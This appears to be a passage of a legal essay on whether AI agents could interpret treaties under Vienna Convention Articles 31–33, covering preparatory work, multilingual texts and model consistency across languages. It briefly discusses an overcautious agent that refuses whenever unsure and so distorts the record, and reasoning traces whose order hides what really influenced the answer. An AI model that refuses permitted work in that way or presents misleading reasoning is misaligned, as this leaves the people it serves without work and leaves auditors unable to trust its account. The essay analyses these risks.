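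The parties themselves could still fill a register with statements. The first government could deposit one every week saying that mapping is lawful, then argue that the second had failed to reply to most of them. The enforcer could be told to treat repeated statements from one side as a single statement, which fits the Commission's doubts about unmindful repetition. It could also be told that an entry establishes agreement only if the other government countersigns it. That would remove the problem of silence, but it would abandon most of Article 31(3)(b), since a countersigned statement is a later agreement under Article 31(3)(a).

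Limiting an enforcer to the register would exclude some genuine evidence along with the propaganda. The Commission values outside reports, such as the UN refugee agency's handbook on refugee status and campaigners' monitoring under the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. It adds that such groups can have their own aims, so interpreters must review their work critically. Losing this material seems acceptable for a treaty between two governments that can write to each other directly. The loss would be more serious for a treaty with a hundred parties, many of which would never deposit anything.

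### Counting an agent's own decisions

If AI agents come to do much of a state's work under a treaty, their compliance decisions might seem to be practice in applying it. An agent that checks whether mapping a foreign grid is lawful, concludes that it is and goes ahead has applied the treaty in a fairly literal sense. Counting such decisions would give interpreters far more evidence than they have ever had. An agent could also record its reasons, which might reveal whether it acted because of the treaty or for some other purpose, something Judge Holtzmann could not find out from the American letter.

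Maas and Olasunkanmi argue in *Treaty-Following AI* that a state should be legally answerable for what its AI agents do, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. That would not by itself make the agents' decisions count as the state's practice. The Commission borrowed some wording from those articles for its 2018 conclusions but expressly did not adopt their concept of attribution. A state may have to pay for damage its agent causes without having adopted the agent's view of the treaty.

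The Commission's approach to junior officials is a better guide. The test would be whether the agent's conduct was unequivocal, and whether the government could be expected to know about it and had failed to contradict it. A ministry might know about a few important decisions, but it could not review a hundred thousand a day, and its failure to object to one of them would be very weak evidence of what it believes.

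The more serious problem is circularity. Suppose the first government's agent adopts the narrow meaning of "infiltrate" in a close case, and then maps the grid ten thousand times. If the next interpreter counts those decisions as practice, the narrow meaning will appear well established, even though nobody has reconsidered it since the first decision. The agent may then consult the record and find support in its own earlier guess. Fitzmaurice's warning about question-begging applies almost literally.

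Agreement between the two states' agents would not solve this problem, because agents built on the same model may share its tendencies. Their decisions would be concordant, common and consistent, even though neither government might have considered the question. Caution could distort the record in the other direction. A treaty-following agent that refuses whenever it is unsure would leave thousands of refusals, which an interpreter could mistake for evidence that the treaty forbids mapping.

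The safest rule is to exclude agents' decisions unless a responsible official has reviewed the interpretation, adopted it as the government's position and told the other party. Ten thousand mapping operations under that interpretation would then count as one statement of position, and the other government would have a clear opportunity to object. The logs would still be evidence of what the agents did.

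A shared enforcer's own rulings should not count as practice either. The Commission distinguishes the parties' understanding of a treaty from the decisions of courts and expert bodies, whose authority comes from elsewhere, often from the treaty itself. If the enforcer rules that mapping is infiltration and neither government objects, they may agree with the ruling, or they may have decided that a single case was not worth disputing. If the enforcer treated their silence as acceptance, it could change the treaty through an uncontested mistake.

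## Preparatory work and the order of the steps

Suppose the two governments in the grid dispute discussed reconnaissance once, before they signed. The second government proposed a definition of "infiltrate" that included mapping a network from outside. The first refused, and the treaty went ahead without a definition. This exchange is part of the treaty's preparatory work. The first government would say that it had rejected the broad meaning, while the second would say that the refusal had left the question open. Article 32 lets interpreters use such material only for certain purposes, so an AI enforcer would have to determine when it may use the record and what it may conclude from it. The answers depend partly on whether the Vienna rules rank the steps of interpretation.

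### The crucible

Within Article 31, the order of the elements has no legal force. In its 1966 commentary, the International Law Commission wrote that interpreters would throw all the elements into a "crucible", where "their interaction would give the legally relevant interpretation". It had to list the elements in some order, and said it had chosen a logical one without ranking them. The American government had complained that an earlier draft seemed to put ordinary meaning above everything else. *The Travaux of Travaux* (Mortenson, 2013) reports that every member of the Commission who spoke on the point, including the American member, thought the government had misread the draft.

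Some lawyers still describe interpretation as a sequence. Georges Abi-Saab, who served on the WTO's Appellate Body, wrote of a "rigid sequence" in which the interpreter exhausts the text, then the context, then the object and purpose, before looking outside the treaty. A programmer would much prefer this account to the crucible, which specifies only the materials to use, because a sequence also specifies what a machine should do first and when it should move on. But a machine built on Abi-Saab's sequence would be applying a method that the Commission expressly disclaimed.

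If the elements in the crucible have no order, an enforcer's answer should not depend on the order in which it receives them. Engineers could test this by giving it the preamble first and the parties' later practice last, then reversing the order and comparing the results. Language models can be sensitive to the order of material in a prompt, so an enforcer could realistically fail this test. Passing it would not show that the enforcer had weighed the elements sensibly.

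### Three gates

Article 32 does set conditions. It allows interpreters to use preparatory work and other supplementary means, such as practice that only some of the parties follow, for three purposes:

- To confirm a meaning they have already reached under Article 31. The Permanent Court of International Justice did this in 1932, long before the Convention, when it gave a treaty on women's night work its natural meaning and then found that the negotiating record agreed.
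- To determine the meaning where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure. The Appellate Body used this gate in *US–Gambling*, after it failed to settle from the text whether "sporting" covered betting.
- To determine the meaning where Article 31 leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. If the grid treaty barred each party's agents from "any electricity network", a literal reader would stop a government's agents from running their own country's grid, and could turn to the record to find out what the negotiators had meant.

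On the strict reading, preparatory work is a last resort. Le Bouthillier (2011), in *Article 32*, describes an approach that uses other means only when the text cannot guide the interpreter, and thinks the drafters largely adopted it. He points out that the Commission called the elements of Article 31 "authentic" because they relate to what the parties agreed when they settled the text or afterwards, whereas preparatory work predates any agreement. International courts had also said since the 1920s that they had no need to consult preparatory work if a text was "sufficiently clear in itself". But as the American delegation observed in 1968, the court that first said so, in the *Lotus* case, had looked at the preparatory work anyway.

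Gardiner (2015), in *Supplementary Means of Interpretation*, avoids much of the difficulty by distinguishing between reading preparatory work and basing a conclusion on it. Humphrey Waldock, the Commission's rapporteur, had drawn the same distinction in 1964. He thought it unrealistic to bar interpreters from looking at preparatory work when a text was clear, since states and tribunals constantly looked at it anyway. On this view, anyone may read preparatory work at any time, and the gates control what an interpreter does with it.

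Article 31(4) also offers a way around the conditions for using preparatory work. It gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, and the proof will often be in the negotiating record. Roberto Ago, the Italian member of the Commission, asked how else anyone could establish such an intention. An early draft required the parties to prove a special meaning "conclusively", but the Commission deleted that word at the suggestion of the United States. A government that cannot show that "infiltrate" is ambiguous can therefore claim that the word has a special meaning and produce the same documents as evidence.

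### When is a text ambiguous?

Article 32 does not specify how much doubt makes a text ambiguous, and its drafters disagreed. Hersch Lauterpacht, one of Waldock's predecessors as rapporteur, thought that any dispute about a provision proved it was ambiguous. According to Mortenson, a Polish delegate in 1968 seemed ready to deny that real ambiguity ever occurred. Either position would be easy to program. Under Lauterpacht's, ambiguity would justify using preparatory work in every case that reached an enforcer, and under the delegate's it never would.

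Anything in between requires a threshold. An engineer could have the enforcer interpret the clause a hundred times without the record and treat it as ambiguous if fewer than ninety of the answers agreed. Article 32 gives no basis for choosing ninety over seventy. The test would also measure the model's consistency rather than the treaty's clarity, and Purushothama and colleagues found that a change of phrasing could substantially change a model's answers about an insurance policy. A government that wanted to exclude the record would look for the phrasing that produced the most agreement.

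Mustafa Yasseen, the Iraqi member of the Commission, had a more basic objection. The draft Waldock presented in July 1964 no longer let interpreters use preparatory work to confirm a meaning. They could use it only when a text was ambiguous or absurd, or to establish a special meaning. Yasseen said he could not accept a rule that let them consult the record only after deciding that the text was unclear, because the record often influenced that decision. A text might look clear only because the reader did not know what the negotiators had argued about. In his view, a text "could not be deemed clear until its entire dossier had been studied".

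Waldock conceded the point, and the Commission restored confirmation by thirteen votes to none, with two abstentions. José María Ruda of Argentina objected that a clear conclusion needed no confirmation. His objection is logical, but it assumes that an interpreter can recognise a clear conclusion without the record. For example, a network engineer would think "infiltrate" plainly means getting inside, but might well find the word less clear after reading that one government had asked for a definition that included reconnaissance.

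Restoring confirmation created a problem, because an interpreter who looks for confirmation may find a contradiction. Mortenson describes three ways the interpreter could then revise the first reading. The record may reveal an ambiguity the interpreter had missed, prove a special meaning, or show that the first reading is absurd given what the parties were trying to achieve. Each reopens the question under another part of the rules. Gardiner agrees that the interpreter must reconsider, and thinks it would be absurd to suppose otherwise.

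If they are right, the threshold barely limits the use of preparatory work. An interpreter may always check the record to confirm the first reading, and if the record contradicts that reading strongly enough, the contradiction itself can create the ambiguity needed to rely on the record. If they are wrong, confirmation can never change the result, so a programmer could leave that step out.

### *Qatar v. Bahrain*

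The International Court of Justice came close to treating it that way in 1995. Qatar and Bahrain disagreed over several islands and shoals and their maritime boundary. In Doha in December 1990, their foreign ministers signed minutes that gave Saudi Arabia until May 1991 to mediate, after which "the two parties" (*al-tarafan* in the Arabic text) could submit the matter to the Court. Qatar applied alone in July 1991. Bahrain replied that the phrase required both governments to apply together.

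The Court held, by ten votes to five, that Qatar could apply alone. It reasoned that the two governments could always go to the Court together, so the minutes would have achieved little if they only allowed a joint application after a deadline. After reaching this reading from the text, the Court said it did not need preparatory work to determine the meaning but would consult it for possible confirmation.

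The drafts gave little support to Qatar. An earlier Saudi version would have let either party submit the case, and the negotiators had replaced it with "the two parties" at Bahrain's request. The Court called the record fragmentary, since it had only the successive drafts and no account of the discussions. It also said that dropping wording that favoured Qatar did not prove that the parties had adopted Bahrain's position, because the final text did not expressly require joint action either. The Court therefore kept its original reading, although it had looked to the drafts for confirmation and found none.

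Judge Stephen Schwebel dissented. He thought Bahrain had asked for the change so that Qatar could not bring the case alone. Because Qatar had signed the amended text, he reasoned, the two governments could not have shared an intention to let either one bring the case alone. He returned to the problem in an article, *May Preparatory Work be Used to Correct Rather than Confirm...* (Schwebel, 1996), where he called the apparent hierarchy between Articles 31 and 32 "unreal".

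The Court's logical point is sound, since negotiators who reject one form of words may simply be leaving a question open. But Schwebel has the stronger argument on these facts. No state has to appear before the Court without its consent, and the drafts were good evidence that Bahrain had taken care not to give it. Mortenson lists the judgment among those in which a tribunal may have played down evidence of the parties' intention in order to preserve a strained "clear" reading, and *US–Gambling* among those in which a tribunal may have bent other rules to use the negotiating record. If he is right about both, a machine trained on tribunals' decisions to recognise ambiguous texts might instead learn to recognise when tribunals wanted to look at the drafts.

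The enforcer would face the same choice with the drafting history of "infiltrate". The first government refused a definition that covered reconnaissance, much as Bahrain refused "either party". On Schwebel's approach, the enforcer would probably conclude that the two governments never agreed to prohibit mapping. If it followed the Court instead, it would note that they did not agree to permit mapping either, and return to the text.

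### The American amendment

Lawyers who disagree about Article 32 often go back to a vote in Vienna on 22 April 1968. The United States had sent Myres McDougal, a Yale professor who had recently co-written a book on treaty interpretation. McDougal believed that interpreters should look for the parties' shared expectations in any available evidence, treating the text as one indicator among many. He also thought they should refuse to enforce expectations that conflicted with fundamental community policies. The American amendment would have merged what became Articles 31 and 32 into a single unranked list, with no conditions on when interpreters could use preparatory work. The delegates rejected it by 66 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions.

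The Americans asked the conference to put preparatory work on the same footing as the text, and a large majority refused. On the strict reading, that vote settles the matter. Le Bouthillier cites it in describing how the drafters chose to give some materials a more limited role.

Mortenson thinks the delegates were voting against McDougal's theory. He argues they feared judges would use a treaty's history to reconstruct its broad goals and then decide what policy would be wise. Ian Sinclair, who led the opposition for Britain, said that interpreters usually consulted preparatory work and that the Commission had not denied its usefulness. Just before the vote, Waldock told the delegates that the Commission had not meant to discourage "automatic recourse to preparatory work" by anyone trying to understand a treaty.

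The vote doesn't show which of these accounts is right. The amendment would have removed the gates, merged the articles and ended the special position of the text all at once, so a delegate who disliked any of these changes had a reason to oppose it. There was no roll call, so it isn't possible to match the votes to the speeches.

The debate on the final adoption of Article 32, in May 1969, is better evidence. Poland suggested deleting the article's reference to confirmation, arguing that a perfectly clear text did not need it. The deletion would have brought the article much closer to what the strict reading requires. Yasseen, the chairman of the drafting committee, replied that it would upset the balance between the different positions on interpretation. Ago, the president of the conference, called the idea most unfortunate, and Israel warned that it would reopen the whole question. Poland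 withdrew the suggestion, and the conference adopted the article by 101 votes to none.

The delegates clearly wanted interpreters to be able to consult preparatory work even when a text seemed clear. It is less certain that they wanted preparatory work to prevail over the text. In 1966 Waldock said it was essential to discourage parties from using it to dispute a result reached under Article 31. Mortenson reads this as another warning against McDougal's method. That is possible, but the remark fits the strict reading more naturally. Sinclair also told the conference that preparatory work had less value as evidence than the text.

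Waldock even gave conflicting explanations of a single word. Early drafts let interpreters use preparatory work to "verify or confirm" a meaning, and the Commission later deleted "verify". In 1966 he said that the deletion made no difference, because confirming included verifying. In 1968 he told the conference that the Commission had settled for "confirm" because "verify" would have come close to bringing preparatory work into the first stage of interpretation. Gardiner relies on the first explanation to give "confirm" a broad meaning, but a lawyer who favoured the strict reading could rely just as reasonably on the second.

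### Interpreting Article 32 by its own history

Mortenson's argument looks circular because it uses the Vienna Convention's drafting history to establish how much weight drafting history should have. In his reply to critics (Mortenson 2014, *AJIL Symposium*), he answers that even the strictest lawyers accept preparatory work as a guide to an ambiguous text. He argues that Articles 31 and 32 are ambiguous about the role of preparatory work, so these lawyers should accept the drafting history of those articles. This is a good answer, although a lawyer who finds the two articles clear can reject its second step. The dispute over whether a text must be ambiguous before preparatory work is used therefore depends on whether Articles 31 and 32 are ambiguous.

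Linderfalk (2014) argues that the aim of interpretation under the Convention is to establish the intention of the states that are parties at the time of interpretation, rather than the drafters' actual intentions. His reason is that Article 31(3) gives weight to practice that all the parties accept, including those that joined later. Their intention is a rational construct, built on assumptions such as that the parties used words normally and made no clause redundant, so nobody can verify it by finding out what the negotiators were thinking. A conclusion drawn from preparatory work is therefore no closer to the parties' intention than one drawn from the text, and Linderfalk thinks that arguments under Article 31 are often stronger.

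Most of the Convention's 119 parties joined after 1969, so Linderfalk's objection has some force. It also exposes the weakest point in Mortenson's case, which is that lawyers have said for decades that preparatory work is subordinate. Mortenson replies that what interpreters do contradicts this stated principle. He adds that anyone who thinks later practice has replaced the original understanding must show that the practice establishes the parties' agreement, as Article 31(3)(b) requires. Statements by judges and professors do not meet that test, because judges and professors are not parties to the Convention.

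Gardiner's middle position seems the best supported. Interpreters may always read the record, but they need a specific reason to base a conclusion on it. A machine could easily follow the first half of that rule, but the second half leaves a choice open, because competent lawyers disagree about whether a contradiction in the record is a sufficient reason.

### Whether readers can ignore the record

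On the strict reading, an interpreter who finds a text clear must not let the preparatory work change its meaning. This works only if people can disregard what they have read. Studies of criminal and civil trials have repeatedly found that inadmissible evidence influences decisions. Shereshevsky and Noah (2017), in *Does exposure to preparatory work affect treaty interpretation?*, tested whether the same is true of treaties. They asked international law students and experts to interpret treaty provisions, and showed some of them preparatory work that they were not allowed to use. It affected the students' interpretations, but the study found no such effect among the experts.

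Professional training may therefore help. The experiment detected no effect among the experts, which is reassuring but does not prove there is none. Dunoff and Pollack, who commented on the article when it appeared in the *European Journal of International Law*, described it as one of the first experimental studies the journal had published, so there was little earlier work to compare it with. The respondents also had no client and no stake in the answer.

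Real courts have more opportunity to deceive themselves. Mortenson quotes Kenneth Vandevelde's suspicion that judges look at the negotiating history whether or not the text seems clear. If the history supports their first impression, they call the text clear and cite the history as confirmation, and if it doesn't, they can disregard it. Similarly, a language model's reasoning trace could begin with the text and turn to the history only at the end, even though the history was in the prompt from the start and had influenced every line. An auditor who checked only that the trace followed the right order would not notice that influence.

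Engineers can run an AI enforcer without the negotiating record, which gives it an advantage over a judge. One copy could interpret "infiltrate" from the Article 31 materials alone and save its answer. A second copy could then interpret the term with the negotiating record as well. If the answers matched, the record would have confirmed the reading in a fairly strict sense. If they differed, everyone could see that the record had changed the interpretation, which is much harder to establish with a human tribunal. The parties would still have to decide which answer prevailed, and they would have to remove any references to the negotiations from the arguments they sent to the first copy.

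This works only if the model was not trained on the record. The Commission's debates on the law of treaties and the records of the Vienna conference are online, as are the negotiating records of many other well-known treaties. If a model was trained on a large part of the internet, its training data probably includes some of these records, along with decades of commentary that draws on them. Leaving the documents out of the prompt would not remove what the model had learned from them. Telling it to ignore them would put it in the same position as Shereshevsky and Noah's participants. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model would behave more like the students or the experts.

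Developers have methods for making a trained model forget specific information, but these have often suppressed knowledge without erasing it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several of these methods by retraining the models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. This restored 88 per cent of the original accuracy on other facts of the same kind. Leaving the documents out of the training data would be more reliable, but a developer would also have to find every summary and quotation of them, and would probably not train a leading model again just for one treaty.

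The problem is smaller for a new agreement. If the two governments negotiated the grid treaty in private, or after the model's training ended, the record could not have been in its training data. The parties could then control what material each copy received.

### Missing and closed records

Privacy creates a different problem because an interpreter cannot use a record that nobody kept or that a government will not release. At the conference in Vienna, Kenya's representative said that negotiators sometimes took decisions informally and wrote nothing down. France's representative called preparatory work unreliable and scattered through incomplete or one-sided documents, and Brazil's pointed out that governments sometimes concealed their real views or had friendly states express them. Preparatory work may be very valuable where the parties negotiated thoroughly and kept a complete record,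 according to a leading treatise quoted in GlobaLex's research guide *À la Recherche des Travaux Préparatoires*, but many treaties do not meet that condition.

Governments can also withhold a good record. Canada, Mexico and the United States did not release the drafts of the North American Free Trade Agreement's investment chapter until 2004, ten years after the agreement took effect. By then arbitrators had decided several claims under that chapter. The Commission thought that a state considering joining an existing treaty was entitled to ask for the preparatory work, but the Vienna Convention does not require anyone to provide it.

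A machine could easily misread such gaps. If a search finds no discussion of reconnaissance, the negotiators may never have raised it, or they may have discussed it informally. One government may also hold the only note of the conversation and not want to disclose it. An enforcer should not treat the absence of a document as evidence that the parties had no view. In the grid dispute, the notes might well be secret, because negotiators would find it hard to discuss how an agent might map a network without revealing something about their own defences.

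Even with every document available, an enforcer would have to decide which of them are preparatory work. The Commission left the term undefined because it feared that a definition might exclude important evidence. Shirlow and Waibel (2021), in *A Sliding Scale Approach to Travaux*, propose that interpreters weigh materials on a scale instead of classifying each one as preparatory work or not. This suits investment treaties, their main example, where the surviving documents vary widely. A scale would be harder to program than a list, because somebody would have to set the weights.

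Waldock suggested a simpler test in 1964. He thought that statements by individual governments during negotiations had little value without evidence that the other governments had assented to them. This test would protect an enforcer against a danger that Madagascar's delegate described in Vienna: a state could take an extreme position during the talks so that it could cite that position years later. The test would also exclude private memoranda that the other side never saw.

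Waldock's test would give little weight to the definition the second government proposed for the grid treaty, because the first government refused it. The refusal is harder to classify. Both governments knew about it when they signed the treaty, but they may have had different ideas of what they had left out.

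## Treaties authentic in several languages

Suppose the two governments signed the grid treaty in both their languages. The English text says "infiltrate", but the other uses a verb that can also mean scouting a place from outside. Mapping the network could then be lawful under the English text and a breach under the other.

### The steps of Article 33

Article 33 deals with such conflicts. Written out as steps, it looks more like a procedure than anything else in the Vienna rules:

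1. Check whether the parties have named a prevailing text. If not, treat every authentic text (a language version they have made legally authoritative) as equal.
2. Presume that the texts agree.
3. If a comparison reveals a difference, try to remove it with Articles 31 and 32.
4. If that fails, reconcile the texts as well as possible in view of the treaty's object and purpose.

A clause naming a prevailing text would settle most disputes at the first step, but such clauses can be hard to get. Pietrobon and Gazzini (2020) report in *Reconsidering Multilingualism in EU Trade and Investment Agreements* that the European Union was concluding its trade and investment agreements in 23 or 24 equally authoritative texts. Only the agreement with Japan gave priority to one text, the English version.

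Crevon and Legum (2022), two arbitration lawyers, think an authentic text can deserve equal weight even if nobody negotiated in its language, because legislators approve a treaty in their own language. They describe a 2007 investment treaty between Mexico and Slovakia. Neither delegation had a member who spoke the other's language, so they negotiated in English, but they made Spanish and Slovak texts authentic too. Translators therefore chose the words of those two texts, and Mexico's Senate voted on the Spanish one.

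The presumption at the second step lets an interpreter work from one text until there is a reason to compare it with the others. Scholars disagree about what counts as a reason, partly because the comparison takes a human lawyer a long time. A machine could compare all the texts every time it interprets a provision.

At the third step, tribunals often look for a meaning that fits every text. In *US–Softwood Lumber IV* (2004), the WTO's Appellate Body considered whether standing timber counted as "goods". The English word has a narrow sense and a broad one, while the French "biens" and Spanish "bienes" are broad, so the Appellate Body chose the broad sense. In *Elettronica Sicula* (1989), the International Court of Justice chose the narrow sense for a treaty that protected "interests" in English but "diritti reali", a narrower class of property rights, in Italian. Both tribunals chose the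 meaning the texts shared, and a machine with a list of senses for each language could do the same.

In the grid dispute, the result would depend on which meanings are listed for each text. If "infiltrate" means only getting inside, that is the shared meaning and the mapping is lawful. If the English list also includes the intelligence officer's broader sense, both texts can have both meanings, and comparing them does not help.

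### What decided *LaGrand*

The leading case on Article 33 concerned two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom Arizona had sentenced to death. American authorities had not promptly told them of their right to contact their consulate. On 3 March 1999 the International Court of Justice issued an order that the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to prevent Walter's execution until the Court had decided the case, but Arizona executed him that day.

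In *LaGrand*, the ICJ (2001) had to decide whether its order had been binding. Article 41 of the Court's Statute lets it indicate provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights while a case is pending. In the French text the measures "doivent être prises" (must be taken), while in the English text they "ought to be taken", and a later sentence refers to "the measures suggested". The United States argued that this milder wording made the orders advisory. Neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever had to rule on the point, although the clause dated from 1920.

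The Court found the texts "not in total harmony". Since neither the Statute nor the UN Charter specified how to resolve a divergence, it quoted Article 33(4) and turned directly to the Statute's object and purpose. It reasoned that the Statute's purpose is to enable the Court to settle disputes by binding decisions, and that a party could frustrate that purpose by destroying the other side's rights before judgment. Provisional measures therefore had to be binding.

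The judges then looked at the preparatory work, though they said they did not need it. Some of it seemed to count against their reading. A Brazilian jurist, Raul Fernandes, had proposed that the Court be able to "order" measures, but the drafters preferred "indicate". When he tried again, a League of Nations sub-committee refused, and its chairman said that the Court had no means of executing its decisions. The judges replied that a decision can be binding even if the Court cannot enforce it, and concluded that the preparatory work did not rule out their reading.

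The Court therefore decided on the basis of purpose. It did not specify whether it had used purpose to remove the difference between the texts at the third step or to reconcile them at the fourth. A programmer would need to know which, because the third step includes Article 32 and the negotiating record, while the fourth mentions only purpose. The Court also compared just two of the Statute's five authentic texts, leaving out the Chinese, Russian and Spanish.

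The Court could have reached the same result with a less ambitious argument. The French text was the original, and the sub-committee had changed the English to "ought" to match it, so the English was weak evidence of a separate, milder meaning. The Court mentioned that the French was the original but did not base its conclusion on that.

Martino's *Determining Indeterminacy* interprets *LaGrand* as the Court using Article 33 to establish its own legitimacy. The judges were deciding how much power they had, and they described the Statute's purpose in terms of their own effectiveness. Another interpreter could have described that purpose as offering states a court without binding them further than they had clearly agreed. Governments that share an AI enforcer should not let it decide the reach of its own orders in this way.

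### Gazzini's proposal and the *Kiliç* case

Gazzini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Article 33.4 VCLT*, argues that AI could transform the interpretation of multilingual treaties. His main example is the trade agreement between the EU and South Korea, which has 273 articles, several annexes and equally authentic texts in 23 languages, more than any tribunal could read. Gazzini proposes that AI tools interpret the treaty in each language, detect discrepancies, group the plausible interpretations and then try to reconcile them. Human interpreters would check the results and choose between plausible interpretations.

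He also cites *Kiliç v. Turkmenistan*, in which he says none of the arbitrators could speak the treaty's authentic languages. This is an overstatement. ICSID's *Decision on Article VII.2 of the Turkey-Turkmenistan Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2012) shows that the authentic texts were in English and Russian, and that Russian was the only one the arbitrators could not speak. The case still supports his point about translation.

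Kiliç, a Turkish company, took Turkmenistan to arbitration without first going to the local courts. The English text allowed arbitration "provided that, if" the investor had brought the dispute before those courts "and" had received no final award within a year. The sentence is ungrammatical. Removing the "if" makes going to the local courts compulsory, while removing the "and" makes it optional, so that only an investor who chooses to go there has to wait.

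Even the number of authentic texts was in dispute. The English version listed Russian and English, while the Russian version also listed Turkish and Turkmen. Nobody could produce a signed copy in Turkish or Turkmen, so the tribunal accepted only the Russian and English texts.

The Russian text used the phrase "pri uslovii, esli", literally "on the condition that, if". Turkmenistan's first translation kept the "if". Three days before the hearing, it filed a revised translation without it, and its translators explained that the whole phrase expresses a single condition in Russian. The tribunal considered hiring its own translator, but the company objected. The tribunal accepted the revised translation, which made the Russian text clearly compulsory.

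The tribunal found the English ambiguous and turned to Article 32. Turkey had signed four treaties with nearly identical English clauses within five days, and the authentic Turkish text of one of them made the use of local courts compulsory. The tribunal adopted that meaning. It added that Article 33(4) would have led to the same result, because only the compulsory reading fits both an ambiguous text and a plainly compulsory one.

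Two other tribunals interpreted the same clause, also without an arbitrator who knew Russian. Crevon and Legum recount that the *Muhammet Çap* tribunal found both texts equally ambiguous, relied on the treaty's purpose and held that using local courts was optional. The *İçkale* tribunal used yet another translation, accepted the evidence of the state's language expert and held that using local courts was compulsory, according to IISD's *Turkey–Turkmenistan BIT*. Crevon and Legum do not think this discredits Article 33, which leaves interpreters some discretion, and they note that one tribunal's award does not bind the next. An AI enforcer would offer less of this protection against a bad reading, because it would probably repeat the reading in every case until somebody corrected it.

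A model that read Russian well could have determined for all three tribunals whether the phrase contained one condition or two, but not how to correct the English sentence. The *Kiliç* tribunal relied on the treaty's history to correct it, while the *Muhammet Çap* tribunal relied on the treaty's purpose and reached the opposite result.

### Detecting a divergence and reconciling it

Engineers can measure how well a machine detects divergences by taking two texts that bilingual lawyers agree are equivalent, altering one, and counting how often the machine detects the change. They also count its false alarms on unaltered text. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes a test of this kind on farm machinery manuals, using two methods of checking a translation. In the first, a model translates the foreign text back into English, and an expert compares the result with the original. In the second, a model compares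 the two texts directly and reports the differences. A known weakness of the first method is that the back-translation can correct an error and so hide it from the expert.

A fluent model might correct the grammar of the English clause in *Kiliç* without flagging the error. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that models which translate competently are often near chance at detecting grammatical errors. Working through English can also distort a comparison between other languages. Gazzini criticises the EU's Court of Justice for sorting fifteen authentic texts according to two English alternatives.

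For the agreement with Korea, comparing every pair of the 23 texts directly would take 253 comparisons per article, or about 69,000 in all. A machine could do this, but if it raised a false alarm in only one per cent of the comparisons, lawyers would have about 690 false discrepancies to examine.

No comparable test exists for reconciliation, because planting a discrepancy does not tell engineers the correct way to resolve it. The 1969 African refugee convention protects people who flee events "seriously disturbing public order". The French "ordre public" can be wider than the English phrase, and the Arabic can be wider still. Fewer refugees qualify if interpreters keep only the meaning common to all three, but interpreters who emphasise the aim of protecting refugees may prefer a wider one. Article 33(4) requires them to consider the treaty's purpose, which they can state broadly or narrowly.

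Gazzini leaves that choice to humans, which works for an adviser but not for an enforcer that acts alone. Martino thinks Article 33 provides a "mere veneer of certainty" and that its flexibility helps neutral judges more than parties who disagree. Two treaty-following agents would be in the parties' position. Each could reconcile the grid treaty's texts in favor of the one in its own government's language and cite Article 33(4) as justification.

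### Whether models answer alike in different languages

All of this assumes that a model applies a rule the same way in every language. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving a model each authentic text of one treaty and comparing its rulings. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of rules.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, asked six low-cost models to judge whether helpers in emotional-support conversations had followed rules, such as asking about a client's situation before offering advice. Each rule appeared in both Korean and English. The models' verdicts differed between the two languages in about 11 per cent of cases when the rule was a plain positive statement, and in 15 to 16 per cent when it contained a negation, condition or exception. In one case, a Korean rule used a double negative to require a summary of the conversation. A model correctly noted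 that the counsellor had given a summary, but it reversed the rule's meaning and found a breach.

Treaties are full of conditions and exceptions, so these figures are worrying, but they probably overstate the problem for a good enforcer. Another model wrote the rules and no human checked the translations, so some pairs may not have been equivalent. Some models also changed their answers when given the same request twice. In a separate run, Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before answering and seldom changed its verdict when a rule was reworded in the same language.

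Some models are much more consistent across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the questions, and Mistral on 50 per cent. The questions called for political choices, so the results show how consistent the models were across languages, not how well they read law.

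The language of a question can also affect which country's law a model assumes. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models about matters such as tax and unemployment insurance without naming a country. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the replies to English questions assumed American rules, and 53.3 per cent of the replies to Chinese questions assumed China's. By contrast, *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) found only small and inconsistent differences between English and Arabic questions about European and Saudi data-protection law. Accuracy depended instead on which law the question concerned, at around 90 per cent for the European regulation and between 29 and 46 per cent for the Saudi one.

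The two results are consistent if language matters mostly when a question leaves something for the model to fill in. An enforcer would know which treaty it was applying, so it should not mistake one legal system for another. A vague term such as "public order" is riskier, because a model reading it in French might interpret it according to French domestic law.

The language a model reasons in may affect its answers more than the language it reads. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that, for moral dilemmas posed in English and Chinese, changing the reasoning language shifted answers about twice as much as changing the input language. If the same holds for law, an enforcer could read both texts of the grid treaty accurately and still favour the English sense of "infiltrate" because it always reasons in English.

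Engineers could run the enforcer once in each language and compare the results, but they should compare more than a "yes" or "no". A Korean speaker who answers "yes" to "Did the agent not enter the network?" normally means that it did not. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) therefore warns researchers to establish which proposition a model is affirming. Matching verdicts can also rest on different arguments. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) found that, in two models, reasoning traces differed more between languages than between two English phrasings of a question.

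If the verdicts differ, either the treaty's texts differ in meaning or the model is inconsistent. To tell which is more likely, engineers would first need to run the enforcer on clauses that bilingual lawyers consider equivalent. If its verdict changed with the language on one in seven of those, a changed verdict on "infiltrate" would be weak evidence that the two governments had signed texts with different meanings.

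## Do the rules settle disputed cases?

Each part of the Vienna rules leaves someone a choice about "infiltrate", but the rules could still settle the dispute if those choices rarely changed the result. In *Kasikili/Sedudu Island*, for example, every test the judges could apply to identify the main channel gave the same answer. Some international lawyers think such agreement is rare in serious disputes, and that a skilled advocate can usually find support for either side in Articles 31 to 33. If they are right, an AI enforcer would still have to choose which side wins, even if it followed the rules faultlessly.

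### The sceptical argument

The argument runs in four steps:

1. Applying each element takes evaluation. An interpreter has to judge what a treaty is for, which outside rules are relevant and whether a silence amounts to acceptance.
2. The rules assign no weights to the elements, so they do not settle what happens when the text supports one answer and the purpose another.
3. Competent interpreters can therefore follow the rules and reach different answers.
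4. The rules therefore give a legal argument its form without deciding who wins it.

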